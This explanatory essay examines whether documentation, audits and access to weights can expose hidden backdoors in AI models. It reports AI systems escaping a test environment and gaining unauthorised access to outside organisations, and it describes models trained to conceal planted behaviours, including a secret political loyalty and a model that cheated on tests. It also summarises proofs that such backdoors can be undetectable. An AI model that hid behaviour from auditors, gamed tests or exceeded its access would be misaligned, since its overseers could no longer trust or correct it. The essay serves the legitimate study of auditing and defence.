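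The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the lawyer Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and that many had so far published either no summary of their training data or only a sketchy one. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, monitor use and work with outside evaluators.

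The AI Office considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. After the AI Office's requests, the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and how their safety practices had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter summarises an open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories warn that the law's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves and want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

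These rules would help the bank if it built its assistant on a large commercial model, because the provider would have to give it a description of what the model can do. But providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply one, unless the model is among the most capable. People who modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Adding a backdoor takes far less than that, so someone who planted one wouldn't have to document the change, and would probably lie if they did. Most honest people who edit open models don't have to write any documents either, so the bank couldn't treat missing paperwork as a sign of tampering.

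The public summary would not expose a poisoner either. It is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, and under the law it should be comprehensive in scope without much technical detail. A provider could honestly describe every source of its training text without mentioning 250 poisoned documents, the number Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, because it would not know they were there.

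### What readers take from a document or an explanation

Once an honest and accurate document exists, people still have to read and understand it. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 participants a dataset with ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it. The eleven who also had a datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others did. The study was small, and Boyd had planted the problems, but it suggests that a datasheet can draw an engineer's attention to issues that are not obvious from the data alone.

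Showing people how a model works can also distract them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Within each comparison, everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the formula behind them. The formulas used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

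Participants who saw a formula with only two facts were better at working out what the model would predict. But the researchers also included unusual apartments that the model priced far too high, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

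This result counts against the argument because an attacker's advantage lies in unusual inputs. The participants were members of the public. A bank's analysts would have more training and time, so they might do better, though training doesn't guarantee it.

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools to look for common problems in a dataset and a model, then surveyed 197 more. The tools included SHAP and an additive model of the readable kind that Rudin recommends. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart from a well-known tool as a reason to think the model was sound. Two colleagues who misread the same chart in different ways don't have a shared understanding of the model.

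Newer experiments suggest that the kind of explanation matters. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easier to check. When checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it. Larger payments for correct answers also made people more careful. The bad results in the older experiments may therefore be avoidable.

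*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which a language model's answers were more persuasive when they came with an explanation, whether or not they were correct. Readers relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. As in the maze experiments, people did better when they had something to check. Documents that give designers something to check, such as a hash or a test they can repeat, should therefore be more useful than paragraphs that only describe the model. To find a hidden backdoor, though, the designers would have to know which test to repeat.

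### A trusted colleague and the xz backdoor

The person writing the documentation can be the attacker, as happened with XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators later suspected were fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the project's releases.

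In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins over SSH loads code from XZ Utils, so the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems without a valid login.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that SSH logins on his machine were using a surprising amount of processing power. They were also taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, studied the code and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the bad releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux and few of the stable versions that companies use.

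Much of the attack was in public view. Anyone could read Jia Tan's contributions and the emails that pressed Collin for help. The hidden program was also in the project's public repository (the shared folder that holds its files and their history), disguised as compressed test data. A compression project needs damaged files to check that its tools can handle them, so a few more unreadable files looked normal. Jia Tan put the instructions for extracting the program and building it into the library only in the release packages. Anyone could download those too, but hardly anyone compared them line by line with the repository.

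The attacker concealed the meaning of the test files, the secret key and the purpose of more than two years of helpful work. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The project's documentation was part of the deception. When Jia Tan replaced the two test files in March, he or she wrote in the accompanying note that the originals had been made with random numbers from one machine and that others could reproduce the new ones. This gave readers a sensible reason for a change that updated the backdoor.

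XZ Utils was fully disclosed in most respects, and its code was far easier to understand than a neural network. Yet for about five weeks Jia Tan knew what the new releases did, while the original maintainer and the people who packaged them for Linux did not. Once Freund became suspicious, he could follow the program's instructions and show that it contained a backdoor. The bank's analysts couldn't have done the same with their network, even if they had noticed the odd approvals.

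Freund succeeded partly because he had seen two clues himself. He explained on Mastodon that the slow logins had reminded him of an odd error message some weeks earlier from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He added that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". If one engineer had seen the error and another the delay, each would have had only one clue, like the bank's data engineer and tester.

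Richard Jones, who works on the Fedora version of Linux, and his colleagues had also seen the memory errors. They reported the errors and worked with Jia Tan to fix them, without knowing that the backdoor caused them. After the discovery, Jones wrote that Jia Tan had spent weeks trying to get the new release into Fedora.

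## What auditors find with different kinds of access

The people who packaged XZ Utils for Linux relied partly on notes that the attacker had written. A bank that doubts its supplier's documents can have someone audit the model itself, or how people built and use it, against criteria chosen beforehand. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it doesn't hire. The argument's second step depends on auditing, explanation and documentation to remove a model's opacity. How much an audit finds depends partly on what the auditor is allowed to see.

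### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by the access they require. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal activity, and train the model further to see how it changes. Outside-the-box access covers how people made and deployed the model, including its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Many arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access. For example, a company might show an auditor the probability its language model gives each possible next word, but not the weights.

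An auditor with black-box access to the bank's classifier could submit invented applications and record the decisions. White-box access would add the file of 12,301 numbers. Outside-the-box access would add the loan records and code that Snoogle used for training, if Snoogle handed over the real ones.

White-box access makes some searches much faster. A gradient lists how much a model's output would change if each input changed very slightly. Anyone with the weights can calculate it directly, but an auditor without them has to estimate it, for instance by changing one input at a time and running the model again. That takes about 20 extra runs for a classifier with 20 inputs, and about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel.

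### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors choose the inputs they think are relevant, so they miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger, including backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Even when a test exposes a failure, auditors learn little about its cause.

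Auditors with a model's weights can use gradients to search for failures. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are secret, by first developing them on models with public weights. Auditors can also train a model on a few harmful examples, which may bring back abilities that its developer had only taught it to hide.

Casper and colleagues think that white-box methods can provide stronger evidence that a fault is absent than questioning the model can. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters conservative and liberal users in different ways. If nothing in the chatbot's internal activity distinguishes the two groups, the chatbot is unlikely to treat them differently. But the internal activity of a capable language model probably does distinguish them, and then the auditor still wouldn't know whether the flattery occurs.

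Outside-the-box access helps auditors trace a fault to its source and look for poisoned data. They can also see what the developer has already tested and test something else. Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through an interface that never releases the weights, or on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

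Cen and Alur put black-box access first. They point out that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, depending on developers' other choices. Records of either may suggest a problem, but auditors need the finished model to see how the system behaves. They compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car. The auditor can try situations that have not yet occurred, use the same test on systems with different designs, and repeat it whenever the developer changes something, without seeing any trade secrets. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access.

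Cen and Alur don't claim that questioning a model is always enough, since it can't reveal what the model's developers intended. One of their examples supports wider access. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave five times as much weight to emoji reactions as to likes, which helped spread posts that made people angry. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and Cen and Alur suggest that an audit of the training procedure might have made the company reconsider sooner.

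The papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because an auditor with white-box access can also do everything a black-box auditor can. They differ mainly over how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur are right that an audit should test the system people use, not just published files such as Grok's prompts. But they also describe the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only for the inputs the auditor tried, and Snoogle's customers would use others.

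### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Outsiders rarely get all three kinds of access to a system that a government has used on real people, but journalists came close in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018.

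Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the material. Rotterdam released the code, a list of the model's inputs, its own performance reports, a handbook for its data scientists and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns and sent charts instead. The journalists found real training records in the charts' code, where the city had left them by mistake. They had contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave them this level of access.

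The model took 315 inputs and passed them through 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each. Its questions, at most 4,500 in total, would fit in a book. But an answer in one tree can matter more or less depending on the others, so reading the questions would not show what the model does to women or migrants in general.

The journalists ran the model on two copies of the training records, one with everyone changed to a man and the other with everyone changed to a woman, and compared the scores. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be put in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. This method treats the model as a black box, but the journalists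 still needed the model file to run it thousands of times and the training records to test it on realistic people.

The records also revealed faults that no questioning would have explained. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, describes a field for caseworkers' comments that the system converted to 1 if it contained any text and 0 if it was empty. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that they did. The training data covered 12,707 people, but only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. From these few examples, the model had learned to raise the risk score more for youth than for any other factor.

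The city already knew about much of the bias. In 2021 its audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded in *gekleurde technologie* that the model might produce biased results, for instance by using low literacy as a stand-in for another characteristic, and that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, told the journalists that Rotterdam had run tests like theirs and found some groups overrepresented among the people with the highest scores. The city changed the model's inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

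The journalists had found a script for such a test in the city's code, and Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it. Lighthouse Reports later wrote that the city had never run code designed to test for this bias. That claim seems too strong if de Rotte is right about the similar tests.

Some officials knew less than others. Richard Moti, a city councillor, insisted that the model had "no bias in both the input and output" in the same year that the city stopped using it. De Rotte could not explain what a 0 meant in the field for a person's native language, though half the people in the data had a 0 there. But the city knew which of the investigated people had broken the rules and would not share this. Without it, the journalists couldn't tell whether the groups with high scores actually broke the rules more often. The journalists therefore matched the city's knowledge of the model in some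 respects and exceeded it in a few, but the city still knew more about this central question.

Amsterdam's designers were much more careful. They built a fraud model with only 15 inputs, using a readable kind of additive model, and the city cooperated with the journalists from the start. Lighthouse Reports designed tests, which the city ran on its own computers, returning only totals to protect people's privacy. An early version of the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens. The designers adjusted the training data, and most of this bias disappeared. But when they tried the model on real applications in mid-2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than others, and women 22% more often than men, and the city abandoned it.

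The designers could have calculated any applicant's score by hand, so nothing about the model was hidden from them. But they did not know who would apply that summer or which applications would contain mistakes, and they could not have learned this from the model, however intelligible it was.

### Models with planted behaviour

Nobody has a full list of the faults in Rotterdam's model, so nobody can say what share of them the journalists found. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor to find it without telling them what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did this with 56 language models in *AuditBench* (2026). Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

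Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from documents that described it. The researchers also used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Before this training, the models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests. After training with the stricter method, the rate fell to about 2%.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025. In every run it could chat with the target model, and in most it also had one extra tool. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups, including one with chat alone, for a total of 11,648 runs. At the end of each run it could make up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

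| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the target writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many questions with the opening of the target's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

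In an earlier summary of the work, from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a slightly higher success rate with chat alone, about 37%.

The three best tools are all black-box methods, and each uses a second language model to write a wide range of inputs for the agent. They work partly because a model that has learned to hide something when it speaks as an assistant may reveal it in another role. One target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When one of the tools had the target write the user's messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then posed as such users itself. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on each of two versions of the model.

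The white-box tools helped mainly with the easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

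These success rates make the auditor look more useful in some ways than it would be in practice. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. An auditor who gave the bank ten guesses would also leave the bank to work out which one, if any, was right.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Some tools produced evidence that pointed to the hidden behaviour, but the agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arose partly because the agent didn't always use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could make the target model continue plain text, it never did. This explains why the technique worked much better when a second model wrote the passages and gave the agent the results.

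Other tools misled the agent. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Petri's summaries mostly concerned dramatic scenarios such as sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

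The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. When one target couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder listed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Petri's summaries described another target becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which the agent mistook for flattery.

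So the agent could have accurate information about a model's insides and still not know what to look for. This is a problem for the argument's second step, because disclosing the weights gives designers a huge amount of such information without showing which of it matters. A better auditor would surely narrow the gap, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the best model available now. But human experts have sometimes failed too. In an earlier contest that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another, the auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately doing badly on certain tests, and they classified only one correctly, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026).

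### Looking for a secret loyalty

AuditBench's models show their behaviour fairly often. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a behaviour that appears more rarely. They gave language models of three sizes a secret loyalty to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to take harmful action, and otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

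The researchers then tried five black-box methods, from asking the model directly about its loyalties to having it write both sides of a conversation. They repeated the tests, varying how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate of any method on any model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty, but not whom it favours | 0% |
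| Whom the loyalty favours, but not the condition | 17% |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so 17% means five answers. A single result of zero is weak evidence, since a method that works 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of failing all 30 times. But the zeros cover five methods, four models and three levels of knowledge, or 1,800 answers. Petri's automatic audits didn't find the loyalty at these levels either.

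Knowing only the condition didn't help auditors at all, possibly because the loyalty also depended on the right politician. An auditor who knew both the condition and the politician could get the behaviour to appear in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations. Even then the result was hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before any loyalty training. To confirm a loyalty, an auditor has to repeat the test with other politicians and compare the results.

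Lamerton and Roger point out that auditors could in principle test every plausible pair of beneficiary and condition. With 50 beneficiaries, 40 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, this would take 40,000 conversations. They consider such a search impractical for even a moderately broad list. It would also find nothing if the true beneficiary or condition were missing from the list, however many conversations the auditor ran.

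The training data was more revealing. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. In a set where one conversation in eight was planted, seven of the 100 got the top rating, five of them planted. In a set where about one in 32 was planted, three got the top rating, one of them planted. That one conversation would have given a reader who looked into it a reason to investigate, which none of the questions to the model at the lower levels of knowledge had done.

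This success may not carry over to a more careful attacker. The planted conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, but Lamerton and Roger cite research on planting behaviour through examples that look harmless. False alarms would also be a problem in larger datasets. In each of their samples, two ordinary conversations, or about 2%, also got the top rating. The largest model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues trained on roughly 155 million documents. At the same rate, a screener would raise about three million false alarms while looking for the 250 planted documents.

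Still, this is good evidence that outside-the-box access can reveal what black-box access misses. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, which they think may work better than questioning. Earlier researchers found that simple measurements of internal activity could detect some backdoors.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can start with what changed. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one, and if the old version is trustworthy, a planted behaviour must be somewhere in the difference between them. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that the two versions give to every possible next word. For a word *v* after a text *x*, the difference is

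Δ(*v*, *x*) = new score − old score.

Suppose the bank's assistant is given the text "The weather today is". The old version gives "sunny" a score of 5.0 and "Snoogle" a score of −3.0, and the new one gives them 5.1 and −1.0. Both versions are very unlikely to write "Snoogle", so an auditor who read only the answers would notice nothing. But the score for "Snoogle" has risen by 2.0, and the score for "sunny" by only 0.1. The method finds the words whose scores rise most at each point in a large collection of ordinary text. It then gives the auditor a list of the words that appear most often among them. After fine-tuning on documents about baking, for example, the score for "cake" may rise even in text unrelated to food.

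Without looking for any particular bias, Kocher and colleagues found words related to more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted in one set of models. Their method matters for backdoors because the auditor doesn't have to find the trigger. It needs the model's scores for possible words but not its weights.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports two other ways to compare versions of a model. The first, a white-box method, isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. On AuditBench, it greatly improved detection in models that had learned from documents but hardly helped with those that had learned from conversations. The second method compares output scores and does about as well. If the earlier version isn't available, it can use a reference model with a safety prompt.

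An even simpler approach is to have a language model read answers from both versions and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this compares well with methods based on interpretability. Both approaches revealed undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini, such as the preview version's greater use of tables, headings and numbered lists. So outsiders can learn things about a model that its maker hasn't published. In another test, both approaches missed the planted behaviour and found real differences that were only side effects of the training.

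*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the idea to models with different designs and proposes it as a way to discover "unknown unknowns" that auditors must then check by other means. All these comparisons need a suitable reference model. The bank could compare its own March classifier with February's, but Snoogle delivered only one finished classifier, so the bank has no clean version for comparison. If someone poisons a language model's original training data, a clean version may not exist.

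### Planted behaviour and natural behaviour

Most of these results come from models that researchers altered on purpose, which may make the auditor's task too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models and could identify the subject of their training from their internal activity, even on unrelated text. The paper warns that ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker traces, and it recommends mixing in unrelated data to make test models more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to check how realistic a test model is. In one, a judge tries to tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's. If the test model is realistic, the judge's accuracy should be close to 50%.

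An attacker can also mix in unrelated data, so the easiest test models are a poor guide even to planted behaviour. They may be a worse guide to behaviour that nobody planted, like KataGo's trouble with rings. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviour will also help with natural behaviour. In their experiments on natural behaviour, the tools they tested did not help.

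*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its method trains 3% to 25% of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. This brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already had a hidden tendency towards it than in models that didn't. The researchers tested both planted behaviours and natural ones in models with public weights. But an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. Wu already suspected that Go programs had trouble with rings, but nobody at the bank had reason to think about the last digits of a loan request.

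## Proofs that full inspection can miss a hidden behaviour

When an audit finds nothing, the model may have no hidden behaviour, or the auditors may have used the wrong method. Experiments can't settle which, because someone may later invent a better method. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, no practical method can tell whether someone planted a backdoor, even if the examiner has every weight. If these proofs covered every model, the argument's second step, that people can remove a model's opacity entirely, would be false.

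### Undetectability as a guessing game

Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly, and on tails, the referee trains one with a backdoor and keeps the key. An examiner then receives the model and must say whether it has a backdoor.

An examiner who ignores the model and guesses is right half the time. To measure how much better a method does, cryptographers compare how often it gives the answer "backdoored" in the two cases:

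advantage = P("backdoored" when the model is backdoored) − P("backdoored" when it is clean).

The examiner is right with probability ½ + ½ × advantage. For example, a method that flags 70% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.4 and is right 70% of the time.

An undetectable backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who knows exactly how both training procedures work and lacks only the key. It therefore meets the standard that Kerckhoffs set for military codes, which should stay secure even when the enemy knows the method.

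Goldwasser and colleagues, who devised the bank and Snoogle examples, gave the first precise definitions of this kind for machine learning in 2022. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient examiner has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined using a number *n*, which is roughly the length of the key. An efficient examiner takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other fraction of that form as *n* grows. If *n* is 100, *n*³ is only a million steps, but a computer trying a billion keys a second would need about 40 trillion years to try all 2¹⁰⁰ keys of 100 binary digits.

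An unlimited examiner can carry out any calculation, however long it takes. No real examiner can do this, but a backdoor that an unlimited examiner cannot find will also stay hidden from any faster computer or better algorithm that people build.

### The theorems of 2022

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that any kind of classifier can be backdoored so that no efficient examiner with black-box access can find even one input on which it differs from the original. The theorem assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some calculations, called one-way functions, are easy to do but hard to reverse. But someone who opened the file might well notice the tampering, so this theorem is a good reason to demand white-box access.

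Their second theorem covers an examiner who receives the network's layout, weights, training data and even the random numbers used in training. Still, no efficient method has more than a negligible advantage. The dishonest supplier can follow the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and needs to tamper only with the source of the random numbers.

This theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the supplier draws at random and never adjusts, so training sets only the weights of the output layer. It doesn't cover the bank's network of 12,301 numbers, which has two hidden layers, both of which are trained.

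The proof also depends on assumptions about which calculations are hard. One version uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Given a description of a lattice, it seems to be very hard even to estimate the distance between its closest points. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone with an efficient way to win the guessing game could also solve lattice problems of this kind, which researchers believe even quantum computers can't do efficiently. Another version, for a different simple network, relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, which is like finding a hidden group of mutual friends in a huge random social network. Mathematicians have not proved that either problem is hard. But new encryption standards also rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, so a fast solution would threaten that encryption as well as the secrecy of the backdoors.

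The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method of this kind produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A dishonest supplier could then produce a classifier in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust ones, because such a test would win the guessing game.

Later papers extended the white-box result to other models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for neural networks in general and proposes one for language models. It assumes that honest suppliers also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscating a program means scrambling its code so that nobody can understand it but it behaves as before. The result is less surprising under that assumption,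 because the examiner has only scrambled models to inspect. It also requires a very strong kind of scrambling that is far too slow for practical use, and the paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extends a white-box result to standard image classifiers, under an assumption related to the planted-clique problem.

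### An examiner with unlimited computing power

Under all these results, an examiner with enough computing power might still find the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves a theorem that holds even against examiners with unlimited computing power. The theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions.

The first layer must be a table of random numbers, drawn from the normal distribution, that turns a long list of inputs into a shorter one. Training must leave this table unchanged. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that a small change in their input can't cause a huge change in their output and a large change can't disappear. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file.

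Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each condition is reasonable. Engineers already use random compressing layers because they shrink data while roughly keeping its geometry. Some engineers also limit how much a network can stretch distances, to make it more robust.

The theorem concerns the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. This is the largest advantage that any examiner could have in the guessing game. If the first layer turns *n* inputs into *m* numbers, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is at most about

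√(*m*/*n*).

Suppose the first layer compresses 1,000,000 inputs to 100 numbers. The distance is then √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01, and the best possible examiner is right at most ½ + ½ × 0.01 = 50.5% of the time. That is like trying to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time after one toss.

Including the logarithm, but still ignoring constants, raises the distance to about 0.03 and the examiner's success rate to 51.5%. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for networks of particular sizes to future work.

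They also prove that the bound is nearly tight, because a quick test achieves an advantage of about √(*m*/*n*). The test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer, and this sum tends to be slightly smaller in a backdoored model. The test is almost useless on a single model. But if a supplier delivered some ten thousand models of this size, all backdoored, an examiner who tested every one could start to see a pattern, just as ten thousand tosses would start to expose the biased coin.

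The table compares the theorems.

| Theorem | Models it covers | What the examiner has | Examiner's computing power | What undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first | Any classifier | Outputs only | Limited | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | Weights, training data and random numbers | Limited | Lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |
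| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks, if honest suppliers scramble theirs too | Weights | Limited | One-way functions and strong scrambling exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Weights | Unlimited | Nothing unproved |

### What the key lets its holder do

An undetectable backdoor may be of no use to an attacker, because others might be able to manipulate the model just as well without the secret key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, backdoor strength, which compares what the key-holder can do with what outsiders can do.

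In their networks, the key doesn't turn a refusal into an approval. It lets its holder take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as almost the same. This could defeat a system that compares images, for instance, by making it accept two different pictures as a match. The strength of the backdoor is

strength = (smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve) ÷ (largest gap that the key-holder ever gets).

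If outsiders can find two inputs whose outputs are 0.1 apart, and the key-holder can always find two whose outputs are within 0.0001 of each other, the strength is 1,000. Any value above 1 means the key-holder can do something outsiders can't.

By this measure, one of the white-box constructions from 2022 gives its owner no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that its strength is below 1, because outsiders can efficiently find better adversarial examples without the key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that no efficient examiner could detect the backdoor, but had not analysed what people without the key could do.

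So a backdoor can be undetectable without giving the attacker any useful knowledge that others lack. If Snoogle had used this construction, the bank could not have shown that Snoogle had tampered with the classifier. But the bank's own analysts could have fooled the classifier at least as well as Snoogle could, so they would have had good reason to reject it, whoever was to blame.

The 2026 theorem guarantees a real advantage, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. Ignoring constants and minor factors, the strength is at least

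2^(*n*/*m*) ÷ (√(*nm*) × distortion),

where the distortion measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. For a layer that compresses 1,000,000 inputs to 100, the first term is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with 3,011 digits. That figure assumes that the computer stores weights to thousands of digits. With the precision of ordinary models, rounding errors would presumably make the real strength far lower. Depth also weakens the guarantee. With a common default setting, each extra layer can multiply the distortion by 100.

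Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea on a small network for pictures of clothing. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and at this size the formulas give very weak guarantees. The square root of 256/784 is 0.57, which would let an examiner be right 79% of the time, and the formula for strength gives a value below 1 even before accounting for distortion. They present the test only as a proof of concept.

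In a separate test on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the key-holder's gap was nearly 200 million times smaller than the smallest gap found by three search methods. This backdoor is much stronger than the theorem predicts for a layer of this size, but the researchers acknowledge that an examiner with unlimited computing power could probably detect one this strong. They think it plausible that no efficient examiner could.

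Knowledge that only the trainer has can also serve an honest purpose. If someone else claims a company's model as their own, the company could use the key to prove that it trained the model. Anyone could check the proof by running the model on two inputs, but nobody could efficiently forge one.

### If computation were free

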